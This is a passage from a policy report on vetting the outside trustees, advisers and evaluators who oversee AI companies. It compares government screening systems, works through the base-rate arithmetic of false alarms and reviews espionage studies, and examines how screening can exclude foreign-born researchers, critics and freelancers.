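- They must qualify for a clearance at the level of the contractor's classified work.
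- The government must approve them.

A foreign owner with effective control can still have its own representatives on the board under a special security agreement, but the outside directors generally have to outnumber them. The outside directors also join the contractor's cleared managers on a permanent security committee, which oversees how the business protects classified and export-controlled information, including in its dealings with the parent company.

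The government tests for independence as well as requiring a clearance, so it evidently does not think that a clearance makes somebody independent. An AI company could also test for independence, using its own vetting in place of the clearance. A "disinterested" trustee would need to have no ties to the company, its main investors or its direct competitors, with any exception put in writing. An exception might be sensible for Stubbs, whose earlier work on Harvard's access to Claude is a slight tie. It would be much harder to justify for a partner in a fund that had invested heavily in the company.

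The rule against any earlier involvement would exclude too many evaluators, so a fixed waiting period would probably work better for them.

Under its published plan, DCSA aims to vet contractors for foreign ownership within 14 days of receiving a complete package in 90% of cases. That target applies to the business as a whole, not to a new director's clearance, so a company that needed both could still have an empty seat for months.

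These contractors accept government approval of their directors in return for classified contracts. Anthropic's trustees oversee the whole company, including its dealings with the government, so they would give up more by accepting the same terms.

### Researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook and TikTok, to study the risks they create. A national regulator, rather than the company under scrutiny, approves the researchers. For many American platforms, this regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because their European headquarters are in Dublin.

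The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data for a specific project, can keep it secure and will publish the results free of charge. If they meet these conditions, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data.

The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to give the researchers what they need. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. The regulator can also end a researcher's access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions, after giving them a chance to respond.

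Under this procedure, an AI company would have to object on a stated ground, offer a substitute such as a supervised reading room, and accept someone else's decision within a month. Citing only "security concerns" wouldn't be enough. The trustees could write these requirements into an agreement with the company without waiting for a law.

The procedure would not catch a spy, because the regulator examines the project, the funding and the plans for storing data but doesn't check fingerprints or search intelligence files. That may be enough for sharing data about how a platform recommends videos, but it isn't enough for an evaluator who gets a model without safeguards and asks it about nerve agents. The full system is also new, as the detailed rules took effect only in October 2025.

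The four systems divide the work quite differently:

| System | Government's part | Private organisation's part | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Passes on FBI criminal records | Runs the other checks | Plant operator |
| Dangerous pathogens | Searches criminal and intelligence records | Judges suitability for the most dangerous microbes | Both must agree in those cases |
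| Foreign-owned contractors | Clears and approves outside directors | Finds candidates and appoints them | Both must agree |
| EU platform data | Approves the researcher and project | Can object on limited grounds | Regulator |

### NSPM-11 and help for AI companies

The US government has offered AI companies some help of this kind. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Most of it concerns the military's use of AI, but section 4(c) directs the Departments of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, joint security exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting".

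Companies don't have to join the partnerships, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* confirms. The agencies had to develop them within 120 days, by 3 October, but the partnerships don't have to include vetting. The memorandum also creates no rights and operates within existing law, so it can't by itself let the FBI send criminal records to Anthropic as the FBI does to a nuclear plant. An agency could probably still advise a company about a candidate who agreed in writing.

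Two months after the deadline, there is no public sign of a vetting programme for AI companies, but one may exist. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that many details of the government's new AI safety process were confidential. Agencies would also have some reason not to publicise how they screen people.

The memorandum doesn't define "personnel" or mention trustees, directors, advisers or evaluators. The partnerships are meant to protect the technology, so they could reasonably cover an outside evaluator who works on an unreleased model. A trustee who reads reports fits that purpose less well. Just Security's discussion of the offer is about foreign employees. A company that wants help vetting its outside overseers should get their inclusion in writing, along with a rule about who receives the results.

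Section 5(b) of the memorandum might give some outsiders an indirect route to a clearance. It directs officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national-security problems. Members of the reserve could have a government sponsor, and so a reason to go through the clearance process.

The legal routes into such work are awkward, though. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examined several. One lets the government share the cost of borrowing an expert but excludes staff of for-profit companies, which rules out people at the leading AI developers. Another can bring in private-sector consultants, but they aren't allowed to do work that regular staff already do. A researcher at a non-profit evaluator might find it easier to take part. But if the government also asked them to judge a company they were evaluating, they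 could face the difficulty that led Paul Christiano to leave Anthropic's Trust.

### Whether the government should have a say

Government help would close the biggest gap in private vetting, but it would also give officials some influence over who oversees a company they regulate, buy from and sometimes fight with.

NSPM-11 illustrates the conflict. Besides offering help, it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to stop the military from using an AI system the military depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two newest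 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, as Just Security recounts. Trustees may have to advise on whether to resist that kind of pressure, so it would be strange to let the government choose them.

President Trump has used clearances to punish a perceived political opponent. In April 2025 he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency who had said the 2020 election was secure. He also ordered officials to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the security company where he worked. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. An AI company's evaluators could likewise lose their clearances because the government dislikes one director on the board.

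A more technical agency might not be safe from this either. The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, might be the natural choice to pass checks between AI companies and the FBI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre gained and lost a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry.

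That report is fairly weak evidence about vetting, because it relies on two anonymous former officials for the new reporting line and concerns tests of AI models, not decisions about people. Some people who follow the centre think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and more money, which would help because it gets $10 million a year. Nobody has shown that officials have blocked an AI overseer. Still, an agency whose reporting line is unclear is a poor place to keep files on the people who supervise AI companies.

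A government check can also protect an overseer from the company, provided the overseer can see the result. Without one, the company alone judges who is a security risk, and it could reject a critic by citing "possible foreign links". That excuse would be much harder to use if the FBI had searched its records and found nothing.

Official advice easily becomes a veto. An independent panel could appoint a trustee despite the FBI's concerns, but that would take unusual courage, and the panel would look foolish if anything later leaked. The candidate would also have no way to contest those concerns, because the Defense Department's appeal process wouldn't cover someone whom nobody had proposed to give classified information.

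The panel could reduce the danger by asking only whether an agency has specific reason to think that a foreign state is directing, paying or threatening the candidate. Asking whether the candidate is "suitable" would invite officials to consider politics. The agency would have 30 days to reply, and silence would count as no objection. A named official would have to sign any warning. If the evidence was secret, a special advocate could examine it on the candidate's behalf. The company would publish the number of warnings along with its counts of refusals.

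Even with these limits, I would use government checks mainly for evaluators who can copy a model or alter its internals. These evaluators could do the most damage, and other qualified evaluators are usually available if one drops out. For trustees, the oversight body should decide whether to request a government check, and the result should go to the panel, not the company.

Advisers such as Professor Zhao fall in between. If she agreed, the panel could ask the FBI about her parents, and she would presumably want to know the answer more than anyone.

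## How often vetting gets it wrong

Any vetting system will clear some people who later betray the company's trust and refuse others who never would have. Professor Zhao might leak after the company gives her access, even if the FBI says it has nothing on her parents, but if the company refuses her, it may be turning away someone who would have kept its secrets for life.

Nobody can know how a refused candidate would have behaved, so a security team could turn away honest people for years and take the absence of leaks as proof that its methods work.

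### The arithmetic of rare leaks

Imagine that 1,000 people apply to oversee AI companies, and two of them would leak. A screen catches 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average:

- It flags 1.6 of the two leakers (2 × 0.8).
- It flags 49.9 of the 998 honest candidates (998 × 0.05).
- That makes 51.5 people in total, of whom only 3.1% are real risks (1.6 ÷ 51.5).

A company that refused everyone the screen flagged would turn away about 31 honest people for each leaker it stopped, even though the screen is fairly good. Honest candidates outnumber leakers by 499 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces far more flags than correctly flagging most of the leakers.

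The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | People flagged | Leakers among them | Share who are real risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 51.5 | 1.6 | 3.1% |
| Screen catches every leaker | 51.9 | 2 | 3.9% |
| Screen catches only 40% of leakers | 50.7 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Screen wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 11.6 | 1.6 | 13.8% |
| 20 candidates would leak, not two | 65 | 16 | 24.6% |

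Catching every leaker hardly improves the last column. Fewer false alarms improve it more, and so does a higher base rate (the share of candidates who would leak). Nobody knows the base rate for outside overseers.

On average, the 948.5 people who pass the screen include 0.4 leakers, so passing lowers the chance that someone is a leaker from one in 500 to about one in 2,400. The screen does help, but someone who passes is unlikely to be a leaker mainly because very few candidates were leakers to begin with.

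A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the company put the 51.5 flagged people through such a check with the same accuracy, about 3.8 would fail again, and a third of those would be real leakers. But the two checks together would catch only 64% of leakers, because each misses some. If a questionnaire and a database search both treat having parents in Hangzhou as a warning sign, they will tend to flag the same honest people. Using such signs also makes false alarms more common in some groups than others.

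### A body of five trustees

If a company draws five trustees from the same pool, there is about a 1% chance that at least one would leak (1 − 0.998⁵). If all five are honest, there is still about a 23% chance that the screen flags at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). The company can therefore expect to deal with a false alarm long before it catches a leaker.

A false alarm also does more harm in a small body. A trust that wrongly removes one of its five trustees loses a fifth of its votes, and perhaps its most persistent critic. But a wrongly cleared trustee may read everything the body receives.

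The company can't measure its error rate from five people. Even with no screening, 99 out of 100 such bodies would contain no leaker, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the screening works. Trustees also differ from the average candidate. They have reputations to lose, which may make them safer, but a foreign intelligence service would put more effort into targeting them.

Vetting only five trustees produces an average of one flag every four rounds, so someone can spend a week on each flag.

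### The polygraph review

The best-known study of these errors is about the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. Federal law generally bars private employers from using polygraphs on job applicants, but the same arithmetic applies to other checks.

The US National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies of polygraph accuracy. All dealt with specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four simulated the general questions that agencies ask when they screen staff. The review concluded that the polygraph detects lies about a specific incident much better than chance, but is almost certainly less accurate when used for screening.

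Its main example has 10,000 government employees, of whom 10 are spies. It generously assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An agency can set the test to be strict or lenient:

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

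On the lenient setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring all 10,000 honest without testing anyone would be correct for 99.9% of them.

The same test does far better on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. At least 83% of the suspects who fail are guilty, because the group contains so many more guilty people. A test that helps detectives investigate a theft can therefore be a poor way to screen job applicants.

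The National Research Council worried at least as much about people who pass polygraph tests as about people who fail them. Officials at several agencies seemed to believe that passing cleared someone of suspicion. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working at the FBI, and the review judged that three polygraph tests over 15 years would probably not have caught him in time. False alarms also did damage. At one point, several hundred CIA officers had unresolved polygraph results, and their careers stalled, in some cases for years.

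The review recommended treating a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee. In October 2006, the Department of Energy stopped using the polygraph to screen staff without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

The same arithmetic applies to any check of similar accuracy, including a foreign-influence questionnaire. But questionnaire findings are easier to resolve, because a company that finds an undisclosed professorship can usually ask for the contract and learn what the post involved, whereas no better test exists to settle a failed polygraph.

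The review also points out that careless disclosure, including "pillow talk", is probably far more common than espionage. An AI company may therefore have more success screening for indiscretion than for spies. If it asks former colleagues whether a candidate can keep a confidence, a bad answer is more likely to be correct than a sign of spying would be.

### Americans who spied

Some known spies had passed government security vetting, a much more powerful system than any company has. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) uses public sources to examine 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences up to 2015. When they began their offences, 138 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

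The government had investigated and approved about two-thirds of the caught spies in the study. That isn't the rate at which clearances fail, because millions of Americans held clearances without spying over the decades it covers, and its data can't include spies who were never caught or would-be spies whom investigators turned away.

Many of the 138 were probably loyal when the government approved them. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel-security research centre, studied 150 spies for an earlier report in 2002. It concluded that "very few people apply for access to classified information intending to commit espionage," as quoted by History News Network. It recommended putting more effort into reassessing experienced staff and less into scrutinising new applicants.

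James Fondren's case is the closest to an outside overseer's. Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, became a consultant in the late 1990s. His only client, a friend named Tai Shen Kuo, paid him $800 to $1,500 each for opinion papers on Asian affairs and passed them to a contact in China. In 2001 Fondren took a Pentagon job and regained his Top Secret clearance, although he had been writing for Kuo for about four years. Some of his later papers contained classified information. The FBI looked into Fondren only because it happened to arrest Kuo at Fondren's house in 2008, and a court sentenced Fondren to three years in prison.

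An AI company's adviser could easily receive a similar offer, and each step would look like ordinary consulting. A criminal-records search on Fondren would have found nothing, but a form asking who his clients were and who ultimately read his papers might have helped if he had answered honestly.

Herbig also classified the spies' motives. Among the 67 who began after 1989, money was the main motive for 37% and loyalty to another country or cause for 35%. Resentment, usually about work, came next at 15%. Coercion was the main motive for five people who began before 1980 and for nobody since.

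That last finding makes it look less likely that someone would threaten Professor Zhao's parents, which is the worry in her case, but it doesn't rule it out. Herbig's coders had to infer motives from press reports and court papers, clearance officials may have kept out the people most open to threats, and anyone who reported a threat instead of giving in would not be in the data. Foreign relatives seem to be more common among arrested spies than among cleared staff in general, but loyalty or affection may explain that better than blackmail.

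Of the spies who began after 1989, 60% volunteered, and foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter. Heuer, in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, reports similarly that over an earlier 20-year period, about 75% of the arrested Americans with clearances either volunteered or followed a close American friend who had volunteered. Screening for existing foreign contacts will miss people who have none until they volunteer.

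Trouble often came shortly before the spying. Herbig found reports of debt problems for 68 of the 209 and of a recent separation or divorce for 19. But the study has no comparison group of honest employees, so it can't show how useful debt is as a warning sign. If 20% of honest candidates also had debt problems, flagging everyone with debts in the pool of 1,000 would pick out about 200 people, of whom 0.3% would be leakers. That is only slightly better than picking people at random, which would give 0.2%.

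Some of this evidence applies poorly to overseers. Most of the 209 passed government secrets to foreign states, whereas an overseer might tell a journalist, a rival or an investor. An essay in a CIA journal treats leaking and espionage as distinct threats, and the motives may well differ. Many of the earlier spies were young soldiers, who have little in common with an overseer such as a retired central banker, although half of those who began spying after 1989 were 40 or older.

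The evidence on when people go wrong applies best to outside overseers. If people tend to go wrong after passing vetting, an overseer's yearly declaration may matter more than the first check.

### Criminal records and credit scores

Employers often assume that someone who has broken the law will break the rules at work. Roberts, Harms and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study*, tested this on 930 New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since early childhood. The team used police records to identify participants' court convictions up to age 18. At 26, the participants answered confidential questions about 11 kinds of misconduct at work over the past year, from lateness to theft.

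Early convictions did not predict misconduct. The correlation was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and people with convictions were slightly less likely to report stealing from work. Low self-control at 18 and job dissatisfaction were better predictors, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.20 in size, but both relationships are far too weak to justify refusing an individual.

The participants reported their own misconduct, and their convictions dated from their teens, so the study doesn't show that a company can ignore a 45-year-old's recent fraud conviction. The link between a criminal record and misconduct may also depend on the job. In American call centres, sales staff with criminal records were about a third more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs for misconduct, but the link was weaker and less certain in customer service. Neither job resembles that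 of an overseer who reads secret reports a few days a month.

Jeremy Bernerth of Louisiana State University and his colleagues found no correlation between poor credit scores and theft or other misconduct at work, according to the university's release, *Researchers find link between personality and credit scores* (2011). At the time, nearly half of companies checked the credit of at least some applicants, Time reported.

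This finding is compatible with the debts in Herbig's study. A poor credit score may reflect unemployment years ago, and someone with an excellent score can face financial ruin six months after the check. An AI company would learn more by asking trustees each year about serious financial trouble, provided that they don't automatically lose the role for answering honestly.

The result on job satisfaction suggests a cheaper precaution, which is to give evaluators a reliable way to get serious warnings to the board. An evaluator who thinks the company has suppressed such a warning has a reason to go to a journalist, so this might prevent more leaks than another database search.

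### The record of AI overseers

We can't tell much from the leaks already described about how often outside overseers betray an AI company's trust. The people who told the Financial Times about the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic could have been overseers, employees or neither. Meta's LLaMA model leaked after the company gave it to approved outside researchers, but their role was to use the model, not to oversee Meta.

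Even if no leaks were publicly known, that would be weak evidence that vetting works. Companies don't publish counts of leaks, and they have strong reasons to part quietly with an adviser who talked too much. If an adviser told a rival something over dinner, the company might never find out.

There are also too few overseers to measure the leak rate precisely. Suppose 100 overseers served for a year and the company knew that none had leaked. The true leak rate could still be as high as 3% a year, because at that rate a year without a leak would happen about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

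### Why vet anyway

Even if most flags are false and a pass proves little, vetting can still be worthwhile, partly because a flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal. If the company follows up with a phone call, an honest candidate who was wrongly flagged faces an awkward hour rather than losing the role. Limits on access can then reduce the harm from the leakers whom vetting misses.

Vetting may also deter people. A candidate with a secret contract might withdraw when they see a question about it on a form, and a serving trustee might turn down an odd consulting offer they would have to declare. The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably had some deterrent effect, but was struck by how little research there was on it. Vetting can also deter good, honest candidates, who may decline a seat because they don't want strangers reading about their divorce.

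Answers on a disclosure form can be useful later even if they reveal nothing at the time. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, had to report his foreign contacts. While passing classified information to his Chinese girlfriend, he disguised her on the form by giving a masculine version of her name. The form didn't stop him, but a false answer gives an investigator something to check. It also makes it hard for the person to claim that the relationship seemed too trivial to mention.

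An imperfect check can also start a proper investigation. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994 and failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. The result could not prove he was a spy, but it led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and they arrested him in November 1996.

A record of who saw each finding makes a leaker easier to identify. Suppose a test result leaks, and the company's records show that only ten people had read it. If one of the ten is responsible, a check as accurate as the original screen would flag 1.25 people on average, and a flagged person would have a 64% chance of being the leaker. If the company had to suspect 1,000 people, that chance would fall to 1.6%. The record also protects people who never received the result, such as a trustee who had criticised the company the week before the leak.

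## Whom vetting excludes

Vetting can exclude honest experts even when it works as intended. A rule against owning AI shares, for example, excludes an honest expert who owns some. Each rule may be sensible, but they all affect the same small group, because people who understand advanced AI have often trained abroad, worked for an AI company or taken money from somebody who invested in one.

### Researchers from abroad

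Foreign-influence screening probably affects the largest group. In July 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the UK with 10 and Taiwan with 9. The 70% can include US citizens, such as someone who came from India as a student and was naturalised years ago.

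Newer figures come from papers at NeurIPS, a top AI conference that accepts about one in five submissions, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) counted anyone with an accepted paper as a top-tier researcher and used the country of their first degree as a rough guide to their origin. A later analysis applied the same method to a sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference. The table also draws on Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* and VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*.

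| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, first degree from China | 29% | 47% | About half |
| Worldwide, first degree from the US | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| At US institutions, first degree from China | 27% | 38% | No figure |
| At US institutions, first degree from the US | 31% | 37% | No figure |

The method misses some people, such as Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. Wang grew up in China but counts as American because of a first degree from Berkeley.

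City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that in 2025, nearly 70% of the researchers who took their first degrees in China had stayed there, more than double the share in 2019. These figures suggest that a Chinese researcher whom an American company turns away has somewhere else to go, but they don't show that American institutions now rely more on researchers from China.

These figures cover researchers who publish at NeurIPS. Few overseers who are charity executives or central bankers do, so the figures are most relevant to evaluators who work directly on models. The next generation of evaluators will probably be just as international, because non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates completed in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

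How many of these people a company excludes depends on what it screens for. Based on the 2022 figures, refusing everyone with a first degree from China would exclude more than a third of the top-tier researchers at American institutions, though refusing only those with current Chinese funding would presumably exclude far fewer.

Export law can exclude someone who passes the company's own screen. According to Just Security, US policy is to deny Chinese nationals licences for controlled weapons information. Companies may therefore have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw weapons-related answers out of a model, even if those people can use the model for other work. This rule would not affect US citizens.

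Companies also face political pressure to go further than the law requires. In April, Grassley and Banks asked nine companies how many Chinese nationals each one employed and which roles it closed to them (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). A company that wants to avoid a second letter could easily make both answers look better by employing fewer Chinese nationals and closing more roles to them.

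### What earlier screening did

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, from November 2018 to February 2022. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases against about 150 people. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, partly because some cases were unfinished and some defendants lived abroad. The cases also included the prosecution of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet-engine secrets.

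But many of the cases against academics concerned ties they had left off forms, and several collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in September 2021. Four months later, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the posts in question. When the Justice Department ended the campaign, its national security chief, Matt Olsen, said it had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" of bias against people with ties to China (Donovan 2026, *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*).

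The National Institutes of Health mostly worked through universities instead of the courts. Its investigations into foreign interference led to the dismissal of 119 scientists, almost half of those investigated, over undisclosed affiliations, patents or grants. Donovan, a former White House official for research security, says some researchers lost access to funding even though nobody had found a credible link to a worrying foreign programme. *Science* reported in 2023 that about four in five of the scientists under investigation identified as Asian. Some had hidden things they should have declared, so it is unclear from these totals how many dismissals were unfair.

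The effects went beyond the people under investigation. Yu Xie of Princeton and his colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Worried people may have been more likely to answer that survey, but an earlier one had a comparison group. In 2021, the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation, and the University of Arizona surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists. About 51% of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others.

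Professor Zhao might remember these cases and decide that an unpaid advisory seat isn't worth letting a company keep a file on her parents, even though a company's questionnaire is much less frightening than a criminal investigation. If she doesn't apply for that reason, no count of refusals will include her.

Exclusion can even help the state the screeners were worried about. Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of America's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. In 1955 the government deported him to China, where he went on to build the country's ballistic missile programme. This is an extreme case, but it shows that another state can still use the knowledge of someone whom vetting excludes.

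### The argument that vetting can't be enough

In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten colleagues asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese nationals from the national laboratories altogether. Their letter, in the Office of Senator Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), gave three reasons why vetting "is not a sufficient safeguard":

- Too many Chinese nationals come to the laboratories for the department to vet properly. It approved about 3,200 for access in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents.
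- The Chinese government hides people's links to the Communist Party.
- It can compel scientists who don't work for it to hand over what they have learned.

In a second letter, Cotton and Mike Lee wrote that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to help the intelligence services on demand (Office of Senator Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026).

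The shortage of screeners hardly matters to an AI company with a few dozen outside overseers. Hidden links do matter, and a private screener is even less likely than the government to find them. Compulsion is the hardest objection to answer, because even 20 years of impeccable behavior doesn't show what a candidate would do if a state put pressure on their family next year.

But citizenship is a poor measure of that danger. Cotton said at a hearing in February 2025 that he was not talking about naturalised citizens or permanent residents (transcript in Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). His ban would leave out Professor Zhao, whose parents live in Hangzhou, but cover a Chinese citizen in California on a work visa whose whole family lives in Vancouver and who never intends to return to China.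 The intelligence law may formally apply to that person, but Beijing would find it hard to enforce.

The senators' argument therefore supports examining what leverage a state has over each person. If a single leak would be irreversible, as with model weights, a company could reasonably refuse anyone a hostile state has strong leverage over, whatever their citizenship. For less dangerous findings, it can limit what the person sees instead of refusing them.

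Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, testified at the same hearing that Chinese law makes it harder for researchers to act independently. But she warned that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China.

### The June 2026 order

The US government briefly tried excluding people by nationality on a far larger scale. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, in any country, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As Anthropic understood it, officials acted because they were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, not because they had investigated these people and found them untrustworthy.

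The order exempted green-card holders, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The department based the order on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but also applied it to Britons and Canadians.

The order covered people who were trying to make the models safer. Before launch, Anthropic had worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to attack Fable's safeguards, and the order would have stopped the institute's British staff from repeating those tests. It also covered cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that controls on Anthropic's foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

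Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, so the effect of the nationality rule alone can't be measured. On 26 June, officials let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's own foreign employees back in (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A German engineer at a listed company could regain access through her employer, but a German freelancer could not. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls four days later.

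The order was an export control, not a vetting decision, and it lasted only 18 days. But Just Security warns that the government could restrict any company's future models in the same way. A company that plans for this has a reason to prefer American evaluators, even if it trusts the foreign ones.

### People with money or friends in the industry

Conflict-of-interest checks also exclude safety experts who hold shares in AI companies or used to work for a rival. Someone who spent three years testing models at OpenAI has the right experience to review Anthropic, but may also own OpenAI shares. No public count exists of safety experts in this position.

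Because the field is young, a permanent ban on anyone who has ever worked for a rival would exclude many of the people who have seen a frontier model being built. A one-year waiting period after leaving a rival would only delay an expert's first review.

Questions about funding can exclude people who have never worked in the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part in it. Both are also among the largest donors to AI safety research. A company that refused everyone whose salary came partly from an investor in AI would exclude researchers at many of the organisations the two men support, including junior staff who have never met either of them.

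An evaluator who gives up such a grant must also replace the money. The obvious alternatives, AI companies and governments, have a stronger interest in the findings than most donors do. It makes more sense to ask how much the evaluator depends on the donor and when the grant comes up for renewal, as in Professor Dobson's case.

### Critics and independent researchers

No standard check looks for criticism of the company, so a critic is more likely to be rejected at adjudication than to fail a check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result, and then criticised it in public. If he were vetted as an overseer, a security officer might consider him a disgruntled former employee, and a call to an old manager might confirm that view. A trustee might instead take his refusal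 as evidence that money wouldn't easily sway him.

If a critic has published confidential documents or broken a promise of secrecy, a company may fairly count that against them. Harsh opinions based on public information don't show whether a critic can keep a secret.

Some critics will also exclude themselves so that they can keep speaking publicly. Anyone who signs a confidentiality agreement and reads the company's findings may have to prove that every later criticism they make comes from a public source.

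The vetting process itself is often the main obstacle for independent researchers. Suppose a freelancer would earn $10,000 for 15 days of testing, or about $667 a day, but must first spend five unpaid days on forms and interviews and pay $4,000 for a security assessment. That leaves $6,000 for 20 days, or $300 a day. A salaried researcher at a large evaluation group would lose nothing, because the employer would bear the cost. Delays also hurt freelancers more, since few can keep three months free for a contract that may never come.

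The expense of vetting can also exclude organisations. Donovan cites an estimate by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that strict access controls could add $1 million to $3 million a year to a university research programme, roughly doubling its cost. Those figures include special buildings and compliance staff, which most AI evaluators wouldn't need, but even a much smaller bill could deter a group of four people.

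The questions themselves put some people off. A candidate with an undocumented relative may not want to list family members on any form, even if the relative poses no risk.

### How several filters shrink the pool

This example starts with 200 experts who could oversee an AI company. The percentages below are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the filters are independent, each removes the same share of the remaining experts as it would of the full pool, but if they overlap, earlier filters will already have removed many of the people a later one would exclude.

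| Filter | Experts who would fail it | Left if filters are independent | Of those who fail, already excluded if filters overlap | Left if filters overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ties | 60 (30%) | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| AI shares or work for a rival | 70 (35%) | 91 | 30 | 100 |
| Donors with AI investments | 50 (25%) | 68 | 35 | 85 |
| Public criticism | 20 (10%) | 61 | 15 | 80 |
| Cost, delay or intrusion | 40 (20%) | 49 | 30 | 70 |

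No filter excludes more than 35% of the pool of 200. If the filters are independent, together they exclude about three-quarters of it, leaving about 49 people (200 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 49). With the overlaps assumed here, 70 remain. At most 130 could remain, if everyone who failed any filter also failed the one for shares and rivals. At worst, nobody would remain, because the five exclusion rates add up to more than 100%.

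The shortage is worse in specialised fields. If 20 of the 200 know enough to check a biological-weapons test, about five would pass the independent filters.

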